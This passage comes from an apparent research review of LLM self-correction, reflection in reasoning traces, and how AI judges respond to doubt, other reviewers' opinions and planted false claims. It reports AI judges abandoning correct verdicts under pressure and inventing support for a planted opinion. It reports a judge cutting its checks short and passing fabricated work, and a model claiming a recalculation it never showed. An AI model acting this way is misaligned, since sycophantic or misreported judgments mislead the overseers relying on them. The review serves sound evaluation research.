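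Huang and colleagues tested reflection by giving the model an extra turn to refine its answer. The share of anchored questions rose from 34.7% to 38.4% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 40.0% to 48.0% in Qwen2.5 7B. When the model instead set out a standard for rethinking the question before answering, the share fell to 24.7% in Llama but was nearly unchanged in Qwen, at 40.8%. These are small models answering factual and everyday questions, and a difference of a few points on 100 questions could be chance. Still, the anchor remained in the conversation during the extra turn, so it could influence the second answer as well as the first.

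## How often self-review changes an answer, and in which direction

In the simplest form of reflection, which researchers call *intrinsic self-correction*, a model is told to check its own answer but gets no new evidence or test results. Unlike the prompts in the anchoring experiments, the instruction adds nothing misleading. There is also no user asking "Are you sure?", since that challenge has effects of its own. Researchers have measured intrinsic self-correction mostly in mathematics and question answering, so nearly all the rates below come from models reviewing answers, not verdicts.

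### Early optimism and its problems

In 2023, Madaan and colleagues published Self-Refine, a method in which a model criticizes and rewrites its own output, often over several rounds. Other groups reported that similar methods improved reasoning, programming and planning. Later that year, Jie Huang and colleagues argued that the gains in reasoning might have come from outside help. Some experiments had used an answer key to stop the review once the answer was right, and some had used heavily engineered review prompts. Without such help, models often did worse after the review than before, as GPT-4 did on the 200 mathematics problems that Reitich reworked.

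Li, Yang and Ettinger (2024) found in *When Hindsight is Not 20/20* that whether self-review helps depends on the questions. They had GPT-3.5 write four independent answers to each question, criticize each one separately, and then write a final answer after seeing all the answers and criticisms. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, an automatic quality score rose from 66.8 to 72.8. On HotpotQA, where each question requires combining several facts, accuracy fell from 80.3% to 76.2%. The criticisms seem to have caused the fall, because accuracy was 80.8% when the model saw its four answers without them.

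Review helped most when the first answers were mostly wrong. Li and colleagues added deliberately bad answers to test a wider range of first-answer accuracy. With those included, review stopped helping once about 50% of the first answers to a hard question were right. The threshold was about 30% for medium questions and 20% for easy ones.

A reviewer that couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones would show a similar pattern. Suppose it reverses a random share *r* of its answers to yes/no questions. Its correction rate and its harm rate are then both *r*, and the change in accuracy is

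*r*(1 − *a*) − *ar* = *r*(1 − 2*a*)

When a question has two possible answers, changing answers at random raises accuracy on average if the first answers were less than 50% accurate and lowers it if they were more accurate than that. With more possible answers, a random change is less likely to land on the right one, so the threshold is below 50%. An improvement on questions that a model usually gets wrong is therefore weak evidence that it found its errors.

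*Self-Reflection Makes Large Language Models Safer, Less Biased, and Ideologically Neutral* (Liu, AlDahoul and colleagues, 2024) tested self-review in three small commercial and open models. On school mathematics, the combinations of model and prompt that changed more wrong answers also tended to change more right ones. The prompt's wording had a large effect too. GPT-4o-mini scored 62.1% on medical exam questions, 63.7% after an instruction to reflect critically on its answer, and 52.5% after an instruction to verify whether the answer was wrong. The instruction to reflect critically lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash's score from 55.6% to 43.4%.

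### Correction and harm rates in newer models

In the broadest count, Zhang tested 29 open-weight models on up to three tasks each. Accepting every revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 models on yes/no reading questions, 10 of 28 on school mathematics, and 9 of 26 on inferring causes from correlations. Overall, accuracy fell in 39 of 82 cases, or nearly half.

Zhang gives full counts for six cases, including the two Llama models described earlier. Rearranging the break-even condition gives the first-pass accuracy above which review would start to do harm, *c*/(*c* + *h*), if the two rates stayed the same:

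| Model and task | Right at first | Correction rate | Harm rate | Change (points) | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | +25.5 | 65% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, reading | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | −1.1 | 87% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B, reading | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | +1.7 | 94% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, mathematics | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | +6.5 | 92% |
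| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, causes | 66.6% | 40.1% | 3.3% | +11.2 | 92% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, causes | 64.2% | 26.5% | 3.4% | +7.3 | 89% |

The bottom three are reasoning models, which have low harm rates and repaired far more answers than they broke. But Zhang picked the six cases as illustrations, and five of them show a gain, so they look better than the full set. On school mathematics, Phi-4-reasoning-plus repaired 27 answers and broke 31, a result that a simple rerun could easily produce by chance. Many of its traces in that test also hit a length limit before finishing.

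Zhang also gave 11 models five review instructions for the same first answers to the reading questions. All five lowered average accuracy. A neutral instruction lowered it least, while those that pushed harder for a change added more errors than corrections.

It may be possible to keep some of the corrections from review even when review lowers accuracy overall. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the reading questions fell from 80.8% to 72.3% when every revision counted. When a small classifier used features of the first answer, such as the model's confidence, to decide which questions to review, accuracy rose to 86.0%. Zhang calls these results exploratory because it is unclear from the records whether the classifier's test cases were fully separate from the data used to tune it.

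### Eight models checking their own mathematics

Reasoning models also review their work without being told to. A model often reaches an answer partway through a long chain of thought, writes something like "Wait, let me check", and keeps reasoning. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of these checks in 3,427 reasoning traces from each of eight models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of mathematics problems.

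Another model, gpt-oss-120b, read each trace line by line and marked every line that stated an answer, or a value one trivial step from an answer. It had to recognize what the problem asked for but not solve it. People checked 426 of these marks in 100 traces and judged about 94% of them correct. A rule-based program then determined whether each marked answer was right.

Kang and colleagues count everything between one marked answer and the next as a reflection. A reflection is confirmatory if a right answer stays right or if the model repeats the same wrong answer. It is corrective if a wrong answer becomes right. The other two possibilities are a right answer that becomes wrong and a wrong answer that becomes a different wrong answer.

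Over 90% of reflections confirmed the first answer, and in most cases under 2% corrected it. Reflection after the first answer used between 16.8% and 47.8% of each model's tokens, although the averages in the appendix are slightly lower, at 15% to 41%. The final answers were only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than the first ones.

Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found much the same in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, which looked at intermediate steps as well as final answers. They used GPT-5 to separate "rechecks", which verify an existing result, from "rethinks", which try a new approach. In Qwen3-8B's traces, 40% to 58% of reflective steps were rechecks, and about 85% to 95% of those only confirmed the earlier result.

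Many of these checks seem unnecessary. In *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) noticed that models often assign a low probability to starting a check that only affirms what came before. When they blocked the word "wait" wherever the model had given it a low probability, responses became 8% to 19% shorter in five models, with little or no loss of accuracy.

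### Whether confirmation amounts to rationalization

Most of the first answers in these results were right, and a model that checks a right answer should confirm it. The thousands of words that follow an answer are therefore not necessarily a defense of it, and the percentage of reflections that are corrective is a poor measure of how well a model corrects errors.

Suppose a model attempts 100 problems, gets 80 right at first, and states an answer five times in each trace. The four answers after the first count as reflections, so there are 400 in total. If the model corrects four of the 20 wrong answers and keeps all the right ones, only 1% of its reflections are corrective, but its correction rate is 20%.

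*First Try Matters* reports the accuracy of first and final answers in its appendix. Dividing the gain in accuracy by the share of first answers that were wrong gives a lower bound on the correction rate, which is the share of wrong first answers that the model fixed. The true rate is higher if the model also changed some right answers to wrong ones, because those losses offset some of the corrections. For Qwen3-8B, the lower bound is 19%, but the correction rate would be 27% if the model spoiled 2% of its right answers.

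| Model | First answer right | Final answer right | Net repairs, all five sets | Net repairs, AIME 2024 | Net repairs, Math500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B-RL | 78.8% | 81.2% | 11% | 0% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.5% | 64.4% | 8% | −3% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 62.3% | 65.1% | 7% | 2% | 29% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.2% | 84.7% | 19% | 2% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 79.8% | 81.4% | 8% | 7% | 34% |
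| gpt-oss-20b | 79.3% | 82.4% | 15% | 9% | 33% |
| Magistral-Small-2506 | 82.0% | 85.0% | 17% | 2% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.1% | 90.6% | 14% | 4% | 67% |

Overall, reflection repaired at least 7% to 19% of wrong first answers, which is low but much higher than a reader would expect from "under 2%". The rate varied greatly with difficulty. On AIME 2024, a set of hard competition problems, the models repaired almost nothing on balance, while on Math500, the easiest set, they repaired about 30% to 67% of wrong first answers.

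Judging by the net repairs, reflection may be more useful on easy problems than on hard ones, perhaps because errors on easy problems are slips the model can recognize. Kang and colleagues note that models also reflect more on easy problems, but they take this as a sign that reflection is poorly matched to difficulty.

However, the Math500 figures may be inflated. Only 5% to 16% of the first answers in that set were wrong, and about 6% of all the extractor's marks were mistakes. If the extractor mistook an intermediate result for a first answer, the correct final answer would look like a correction.

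An early-stopping experiment partly avoids this problem. When a small detector ended Qwen3-8B's reasoning at its first answer, the model used 30% fewer tokens but made about a quarter more errors, with accuracy falling from 84.7% to 80.9%. The detector sometimes makes mistakes, but the result is good evidence that the reflections were correcting some wrong answers.

A wrong answer that survives every check doesn't establish rationalization, because the model may be unable to solve the problem. The low repair rate on AIME could therefore reflect either attachment to the first answer or a lack of ability. Comparing reflection with fresh attempts would help distinguish the two, since a model that lacks the ability will probably fail again when it starts afresh. The AIME traces could allow this comparison because each model attempted each problem 32 times. If fresh attempts succeeded more often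 than reflection on problems where the first answer was wrong, the first answer would be making the model less likely to correct its error.

### What models learn from reflective examples

Training on reflective examples makes models more accurate, which is surprising if reflection rarely changes an answer. To find out why, Kang and colleagues took traces that ended correctly and stated the right answer more than six times. They cut the traces off after the first stated answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, which gave six training sets with different amounts of reflection. Each set had the same number of tokens, about 28 million. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on each set.

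Models trained on traces cut at the sixth answer scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on traces cut at the first. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of the gain, and reflection after the first answer accounted for only 0.3. When the training traces came from DeepSeek-R1 instead of Qwen3-8B, better first answers added 2.65 points and later reflection added 1.15. Kang and colleagues suggest that reflective traces teach a model several ways to solve the same problem. The advantage can't come from a wider range of problems, since the sets with more reflection contained fewer problems.

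In another experiment, training models on more examples of successful correction didn't make them better at correcting errors. The share of training traces that included a successful correction ranged from none to all. After training, the chance that a wrong answer was followed by a right one was between 3.6% and 5.9%, with no upward trend as that share increased.

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, had a similar effect. It improved first answers by 7.7 points in a 7-billion-parameter model and 4.6 points in a 32-billion-parameter model, while the contribution of reflection grew by 0.1 and 0.3 points, respectively.

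### Planted errors and repeated errors

Models can be much better at correcting an error that someone else has planted. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested this with seven models. Each model started solving a problem and stopped after 100 tokens. Another model then inserted an error into the partial solution, and the original model continued as if it had written everything itself. In one problem, overtime pays 1.2 times the normal rate, but the altered solution said 1.5. Llama 3.3 70B first calculated with 1.5, then identified the mismatch with the problem and corrected it.

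| School mathematics problems solved | No planted error | Error planted in the model's own reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% |
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7% | 9.3% |

DeepSeek-R1's result means that a model can correct its own earlier text, which counts against any claim that reasoning models only justify what they have written. But planted errors are unusually easy to correct. These models could solve nearly all of the problems without a planted error, and the error often contradicted something in the question. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that such errors may make recovery artificially simple. The models also hadn't stated a final answer yet, so they had no complete verdict to justify.

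A model's errors tend to come from something it misunderstood or couldn't do, so it may make the same mistake when it checks its answer. In the chatbot case, a judge that wrote "the customer never asked to continue" could find the contradiction in the transcript. But if the judge gave a 2 because it underestimates how much repetition annoys customers, nothing in the transcript would contradict it.

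*Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) tested eight models on an open-ended task. Each had to write trick questions in the style of the cognitive reflection test without copying existing ones. Three of the eight also evaluated whether each question followed the rules. Each model then reflected on why its rejected questions had failed and tried to replace them.

The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%, so the models replaced about 27% of their failed questions with valid ones. Some of this gain came from the study's design. The evaluators told the models which questions had failed, which an unaided judge wouldn't know, and the models kept every question that had passed, so the harm rate had to be zero. Simply trying again worked about as well as two of the three reflection methods. The third, in which the model explained the failure, did slightly better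 overall, but not reliably within most individual models. The five reasoning models and the other three both gained about 22 points on average.

When a second attempt also failed, it broke the same kind of rule as the first in 85.4% of cases. A few kinds of failure were so common that random draws from them would have matched 74.7% of the time, so only about 11 points of the repetition were attributable to the individual case.

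One example does look like rationalization. OpenAI's o4-mini proposed a well-known riddle about lily pads, reasoning incorrectly that it wasn't part of the test. On its second attempt, it justified the choice and used the riddle again. Weatherhead and colleagues point out that models can list the original test questions when asked, so the missing step was using this knowledge while checking.

### The guess before the reasoning

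A model can favour an answer before it has written anything. In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) measured this preference by making a reasoning model skip its thinking and answer immediately. Because a model may lean towards several answers at once, they collected 64 of these guesses per question. They then compared the guesses with the answer the model gave after reasoning normally. The tasks were counting letters in words, logic puzzles and competition mathematics.

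DeepSeek-R1's guesses before reasoning were often wrong. Most of its guesses were right on only 55.8% of letter-counting questions in Chinese, but after reasoning it answered 99.2% correctly. In one English example, it guessed that "strawberry" has two r's. It then counted three, but wrote several more rounds of doubts before giving the right answer.

Dang and colleagues split the questions in half by how far the models' guesses were from their final answers. In the half with the larger gap, reasoning was 21% to 43% longer on the three main datasets. Harder questions don't seem to explain the difference, because the models took about as long to reach their first answer in both halves and added the extra length while checking it.

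Two interventions support a causal link:

- When DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B first reached an answer, Dang and colleagues deleted the question from its prompt, leaving only its reasoning. The reasoning after that point became 31% to 53% shorter. Accuracy fell by less than one point on letter counting and rose on the harder tasks, largely because the model now solved some problems on which it had previously got stuck repeating itself.
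- They trained the same model on repeated statements of a wrong answer to questions it had guessed well. Its reasoning became 28% longer than after training on unrelated wrong statements, and its accuracy fell from 89.5% to 83.4%. Training on the right answers to questions it had guessed badly had the opposite effect.

The deletion test can be interpreted another way, because a careful solver also looks back at the question to check an answer. Deleting the question prevents these legitimate checks as well as reminders of the guess. The training experiment is stronger evidence because it changed the guess and left the question in place.

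These results are the opposite of what rationalization usually means. The reasoning usually overruled the guess, and the guess then led the model to doubt a correct result. But a false guess also lowered accuracy, so it can have some influence on the answer. This complicates the use of fresh re-judgments as a baseline. Hiding a judge's first verdict removes the influence of the written score, but the judge may form the same first impression each time it reads the case, so two fresh verdicts can agree because they share a bias. Dang and colleagues tested only tasks with numerical or multiple-choice answers, and note that it isn't yet clear how to define such a guess for open-ended work.

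### Confidence after a second look

A review that doesn't change the verdict can still be useful if it makes the judge's confidence more accurate, because a pipeline could then send doubtful cases to a person. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, tested this kind of review with reasoning models on difficult science and general-knowledge questions. A model first gave an answer and its confidence. In a new session, it saw its earlier reasoning and gave a new confidence score, but could not change the answer.

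One question was about the year Jasper Johns commissioned a particular kind of work from Richard Serra. The model answered 1961 with 75% confidence, but the correct year was 1969. When told in the second prompt to look for flaws in the reasoning, the model noted that it had relied on rough guesses about the artists' lives and lowered its confidence to 20%.

Mei and colleagues measured the average gap between models' stated confidence and their accuracy. A neutral request to reconsider made this gap slightly larger on average, while a request to find flaws generally reduced it. The benefit was largest on the hardest questions. OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 improved, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident.

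The improvement could have happened even if the models couldn't tell which answers were wrong. They were overconfident to begin with, so a prompt that lowered confidence in every answer by the same amount would also reduce the average gap. On the easiest of the three datasets, the most critical version of the prompt slightly increased the gap. That version also hid the earlier confidence score, and models judged their reasoning more conservatively without that score, which fits the finding that earlier scores pull later ones towards them.

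More reasoning before the first answer wasn't a reliable substitute for this kind of review. It improved calibration when it also improved accuracy, but on obscure factual questions, where it hardly raised accuracy, it made models more confident in their wrong answers.

### Which tasks benefit, and what is known about judges

Self-review helps most when the second pass removes whatever made the first answer poor. When Liu, AlDahoul and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash answer school mathematics problems without showing its working, it scored 37.3%. It scored 88.1% after critically reflecting on its answers, but 93.1% when it worked step by step from the start, so the second pass had mainly given it a chance to do the working.

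Something similar may explain the largest gains in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), which compares review methods across several models. Self-Refine raised the average score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from 18.6% to 40.7%. These questions normally have four options, so guessing would score 25%. If Tie and colleagues used that format, a starting score of 18.6% suggests that some first answers were in an unusable form. On school mathematics, the best unaided review method scored 92.2%, compared with 92.0% for a single step-by-step answer. Review also helped DeepSeek-V3 only slightly, and that model had already been trained to do some self-checking.

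It also matters whether the model has anything to check the answer against. Butler, Kozodoi and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, tested seven Amazon and Anthropic models. A model can check a mathematics answer by redoing the calculation, and one round of review raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on 100 problems from 74% to 86%. Three rounds raised it to 88%. Most models showed mixed results or got worse when they reviewed database queries, because a model can't tell from reading a query whether it will return the right rows. Review didn't consistently improve translations either.

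The task in that study closest to judging was deciding whether a film review was positive or negative. The small model Nova Micro's accuracy rose from 85% to 95% after one round of self-review, but the accuracy of two larger Nova models didn't change. The test had only 100 film reviews, and the results don't show how many errors self-review corrected and how many it introduced.

Models may spot a broken rule more easily than a flaw in their reasoning. Liu, AlDahoul and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini review 927 translations, including 445 of offensive sentences that it should have refused to translate. It blocked 75.8% of the offensive ones (the correction rate) and wrongly blocked 2.2% of the others (the harm rate). None of Zhang's six cases had a correction rate above 48.1%. With other review prompts, overall accuracy in the translation test was as low as 63.1%.

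But the model was first asked to translate the content and then asked whether it was acceptable, so its second answer was its first explicit verdict on safety rather than a revision of an earlier one. A judge that has already applied a rubric has less to gain from applying it again. The comparison would be closer if the judge had overlooked a criterion and the second prompt pointed it out.

Very few published figures show how often judges correct their wrong verdicts, or spoil their right ones, when they review them. The clearest come from Yin and colleagues, who found that Claude Opus 4.6 corrected about a quarter of its wrong verdicts and changed no right ones to wrong, but these figures cover only fake citations. No comparable figures appear to exist for the strongest models of late 2026, whether they are judging or solving problems.

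Revision rates from mathematics are a poor substitute for rates measured on judges. Most arithmetic slips leave a contradiction that a model can find by recalculating. But a judge that gives a 2 instead of a 4 may have misread the rubric in a consistent way, and it is likely to apply the same reading when it checks. To find out whether reflection helps a particular judge, a developer therefore has to test it on that judge's own cases.

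## How judges respond to criticism and to other reviewers' opinions

Asking a judge to reconsider can suggest that its verdict was wrong. People rarely question an answer they are happy with, so a model trained on human conversation may treat "Are you sure?" as evidence of a mistake. That inference is fair if a supervisor queries only the verdicts that look wrong, but not if a pipeline sends every verdict back for reflection, because the request then gives no information about any particular verdict. In the chatbot case, a judge that moves from 2 to 3 after such a request may have noticed the ignored message, or it may be yielding to apparent disapproval.

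Giving way like this is a form of *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to accommodate a user's apparent beliefs or preferences at the expense of sound judgment. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) defines factual sycophancy as endorsing a claim the model would otherwise recognize as false, because the user appears to support it.

Training models to act as assistants seems partly responsible for their giving up correct answers when questioned. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) compares base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions trained further as assistants. When asked only "Are you sure?", the base models gave up at most 20% of their correct answers in nearly every group of questions. The assistants gave up more than half of the correct answers they held loosely, and between 6% and 52%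 of those they held most firmly.

### The FlipFlop experiment

In the FlipFlop experiment, the best-known early measurement of how models respond to challenges, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (*Are You Sure?*, 2023) gave ten models seven classification tasks, such as identifying logical fallacies and answering science questions. After each answer, a simulated user sent one of five challenges, and the model either confirmed its answer or changed it. None of the challenges contained an argument, although one mentioned a teacher's opinion and another mentioned a PhD.

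Across 67,640 conversations, the models changed 46% of their answers on average, and accuracy fell by an average of 17 points. The drop depended heavily on the wording of the follow-up. It was 7.2 points after "Are you absolutely certain about that?" and 22.9 points after "I don't think so, are you sure?"

Every model changed wrong answers more often than right ones, so the changes weren't completely arbitrary. GPT-4 changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones. But because 88.4% of its initial answers were right, it needed to correct wrong answers at 7.6 times the rate it spoiled right ones just to maintain its accuracy, which instead fell by 6.4 points.

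The experiment had no neutral control, so it can't show how many answers would have changed if the user had asked for a second answer without expressing doubt.

### Challenging newer judges

*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, challenged the verdicts of nine AI judges from four companies, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The judges assessed whether content was unsafe, toxic or written by AI, and how far political answers hedged or refused. The table shows how many verdicts differed from the judge's original verdict after one challenge and after ten. A score on the 1–5 scale generally had to move by at least two points to count as different.

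| Challenge | Yes/no verdicts, after one | Yes/no verdicts, after ten | 1–5 scores, after one | 1–5 scores, after ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 14.0% | 26.7% | 0.5% | 12.3% |
| Counterargument | 19.4% | 24.0% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| An expert's disagreement | 21.5% | 26.0% | 6.2% | 12.7% |
| Disagreement from three reviewers | 32.3% | 43.5% | 22.0% | 39.6% |

For comparison, the experimenters repeated the original prompt, added a random string to it, or swapped the order of two arguments. Judges changed only 2% to 9% of their verdicts in these neutral tests. Claude Opus 4.6 changed the fewest, at 2%, but it changed 44% under sustained pressure. A judge that gives the same verdict on every rerun may still change it when challenged. But Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.1 changed only 7% and 9% of their verdicts after a first challenge, barely more than in the neutral tests.

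On the datasets that include correct verdicts, 56% to 63% of the flips after scripted challenges were from right to wrong. The study attributes this to sycophancy overpowering accurate reassessment. However, a judge that reversed yes/no verdicts at random would produce the same share if about 60% of its first verdicts were right. The result is therefore evidence that challenges don't help judges find their errors, but not that challenges steer them towards wrong verdicts. The experimenters also chose borderline items, and flip rates under scripted challenges were 5 to 13 percentage points lower on an unfiltered sample from one dataset.

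The neutral tests were fresh judgments, not second looks without a challenge. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, used a closer control. They gave eleven recent models a conversation that already contained an answer and asked for the answer again, with or without a challenge first. On 240 moral questions, the effect depended on whether the user stated the opposite opinion or merely expressed doubt:

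| Extra flips compared with the control (points) | User states the opposite opinion | User expresses mild doubt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

Across ten of the models, how easily opinions swayed a judge was almost unrelated to how easily doubt did. A judge that resists a user's stated opinion may therefore still change its verdict when a reflection prompt sounds doubtful.

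### Recalculating or giving way

The same challenge can lead one model to reassess its answer and another to defer. Huang and Zhang also gave the models arithmetic problems so that they could tell which changed answers were corrections. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed its calculations in 15% of replies without a challenge and in 70% to 91% under four of the six polite challenges. Between 85% and 94% of those recalculations reached the correct answer. When the user stated the opposite opinion, Sonnet gave up wrong answers 51 percentage points more often than right ones.

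Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers 16.5 points more often than wrong ones. When given the same stated opinion, it switched sides in 98% of the replies with no visible calculation. One reply referred to a recalculation but didn't show one, and gave a new wrong value.

Challenging an answer can't give a model knowledge it lacks. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) tested mostly small open-weight models on short factual questions. Telling a model that its answer was wrong, without offering another, made right answers unstable but fixed almost no wrong ones. Qwen2.5-7B kept 81 wrong answers after one neutral request to answer again. Further requests fixed two of them and a new chat fixed none, while telling the model the correct answer fixed 75% to 95%.

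Naming a specific answer in an objection also sways models when that answer is wrong. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?* by Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), which also tested small open-weight models, this raised the share of replies that matched that answer by 14 to 50 percentage points.

### Deference when there is nobody to please

A judge in an automated pipeline usually has no user to please, but it may still defer to others' claims. Shapira and colleagues told four recent models either that the user would see their answer or that only an independent grader would. A user's false belief shifted their answers by a similar amount in both conditions. The models followed false claims from apparently reliable sources more often than they followed the user's. Shapira and colleagues therefore argue that sycophancy is largely a failure to weigh evidence, in which models give unsupported assertions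 too much weight. This fits the finding that Gemma gave too much weight to opposing advice.

*Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar, 2026) reports that a single note from a supposedly verified source overturned 45% to 88% of correct answers in seven of eight models. In three open-weight model families, removing an internal pattern associated with such sources reduced this deference by 65 to 80 points, while removing the pattern for users had much less effect. By contrast, Shapira and colleagues found that disabling the weights behind sycophancy also made models update less on reliable sources. Deference to users and deference to authoritative sources may share some internal mechanisms without being identical, so a judge trained not to flatter users could still defer to reviewers.

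*Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) found that models endorsed a counterargument more readily when a user sent it as a follow-up than when the models compared both answers side by side.

### A false opinion given to judges that can check

Some newer judges receive a record of everything an AI agent did and can check the result by running code, querying databases, opening files or searching the web. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested whether this ability keeps judges from being swayed by other reviewers' mistaken opinions. The tasks came from five datasets covering databases, file management, web research, work in a computer terminal and software repairs. Each dataset had its own way of determining whether the agent had succeeded, independent of the judge.

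For each task, the experiment went as follows:

1. The judge assesses the agent's work three times, and the experimenters take the majority verdict.
2. They add a sentence to the judge's instructions in which a supposed expert confidently states the opposite verdict, without giving any evidence.
3. The judge assesses the same work three more times, and they take the majority again.

| Judge | Right verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected | Accuracy without the opinion | Accuracy with it |
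|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 287 of 747 (38%) | 150 of 232 (65%) | 76.3% | 62.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78 of 731 (11%) | 81 of 247 (33%) | 74.7% | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 169 of 707 (24%) | 126 of 273 (46%) | 72.1% | 67.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 196 of 691 (28%) | 120 of 289 (42%) | 70.5% | 62.8% |

On average across the five datasets, the opinion overturned 40% of Opus's correct verdicts, the highest rate of the four judges. Opus was also the most accurate judge without the opinion. Rates for single datasets ranged from 3% for Sonnet on software repairs to 77% for Qwen on database tasks, though Qwen's rate comes from only 47 correct verdicts, 36 of which were overturned. Sonnet's low rate on software repairs may be partly due to self-preference, because Sonnet had also produced the work it was judging.

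Some of these flips may be random variation, which taking a majority of three reduces but doesn't eliminate. Brown and colleagues didn't report a second round without the opinion, but they tested a much weaker remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work. That remark overturned 8% of correct verdicts, while the expert's opinion overturned 26% in the matched test, so chance is unlikely to explain most of the effect.

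### Whether deferring was unreasonable

All four judges followed the opinion more often when it was right than when it was wrong, so they weren't simply copying it. The opinion always contradicted the judge's first verdict, which means it was right only when the judge had been wrong, about a quarter of the time. The judges had no way of knowing this, and a confident expert is usually right more often than that, so some deference would be sensible.

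The flip rates can be used to estimate how accurate a reviewer has to be for deference to pay off. Suppose the reviewer is right with probability *q* on every case, and the judge keeps its verdict whenever the reviewer agrees. If *c* and *h* are the correction and harm rates when the reviewer disagrees, the change in accuracy is

(1 − *a*)*qc* − *a*(1 − *q*)*h*

A reviewer improves Opus's accuracy if the reviewer's own accuracy, *q*, is above about 0.66, and Sonnet's if *q* is above about 0.49. In practice these thresholds may be higher, because reviewers and judges tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases.

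But these judges could check the work directly, so they didn't have to rely on a reviewer's reputation. An unsupported opinion should make little difference when the evidence is decisive.

The opinion's wording affected how much it influenced the judge. In a separate test by Brown and colleagues, Sonnet marked which types of error appeared in failed work, then read a reviewer's note about types it had left unmarked. It added 46% to 65% of these when the reviewer asserted that the errors were present, but 22% to 24% when the reviewer only asked it to check. Attributing the claim to an expert had about twice the effect of attributing it to another AI judge (80% and 38%). Confident wording had nearly three times the effect of hedged wording. If reflection prompts work the same way, asking a judge to check for an error is safer than telling it that there is one.

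False opinions that the work had failed generally overturned a larger share of correct verdicts than false opinions that it had succeeded. On web research, false reports of failure overturned 53% of correct verdicts, compared with 14% for false reports of success. The exception was software repairs, where false reports of success overturned 36% and false reports of failure overturned 21%.

### Three patterns in the harmful flips

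To find out how the judges went wrong, Brown and colleagues had three other AI models compare each harmful flip with the same judge's work on the same task without the opinion. The models sorted the flips into three patterns:

- **Deferring after reaching the right conclusion.** In one database task, the judge confirmed that the agent had correctly transferred all 200 customer records. It then noted that the expert disagreed and changed its verdict to failure, with its stated confidence falling from 99% to 70%.
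- **Inventing support.** A judge confirmed that all nine files were in the right folders, then failed the work on the grounds that the agent had used the wrong directory. Its own check had shown that the directory was the correct one.
- **Stopping the search early.** An agent should have analysed a database of about 300,000 employees but made up a table of 12. Without the opinion, the judge found the real data and scored the work 25 out of 100. With an opinion that the work was complete, it made 11 checks instead of 30, never queried the real tables and gave a score of 95.

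Deference made up 75% of Opus's harmful flips and 67% of Sonnet's, while the two open-weight judges' flips were spread more evenly across the three patterns. Deference isn't always rationalization. In the database case, the judge gave the expert's opinion as its reason, and that may well have been the real reason.

Other cases in the same category look more like rationalization. One judge was checking whether an agent had correctly identified five musical instruments in a museum. The agent had called one a huqin, while the museum called it an erhu, which belongs to the huqin family. Without the opinion, the judge usually accepted the broader name as close enough, but with the opinion it cited that name as a reason to fail the work. The 67% and 75% include both kinds of case, so they don't measure how often judges rationalized.

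The classification is also uncertain. The classifying models were given the correct outcome and the planted opinion, and had to choose one of the three patterns, with no option for chance variation. One of them, Opus 4.7, was also one of the judges under study. Three people independently classified 97 of the flips, and the models agreed with the human majority on 74% of them. The people attributed 73% of these flips to deference, 18% to stopping early and 9% (nine flips) to invention, whereas the models attributed 26 flips to invention. The human check supports the finding that deference was the most common pattern, but not the exact shares for each judge.

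### Why longer investigations went with more flips

The two Claude judges changed right verdicts to wrong ones more often when they investigated for longer. The correlation between the number of turns and these harmful flips was +0.21 for Opus and +0.23 for Sonnet, compared with −0.27 for GPT-OSS and −0.12 for Qwen. Brown and colleagues suggest that the Claude judges used the extra investigation to justify the opinion, so telling them to look harder wouldn't help.

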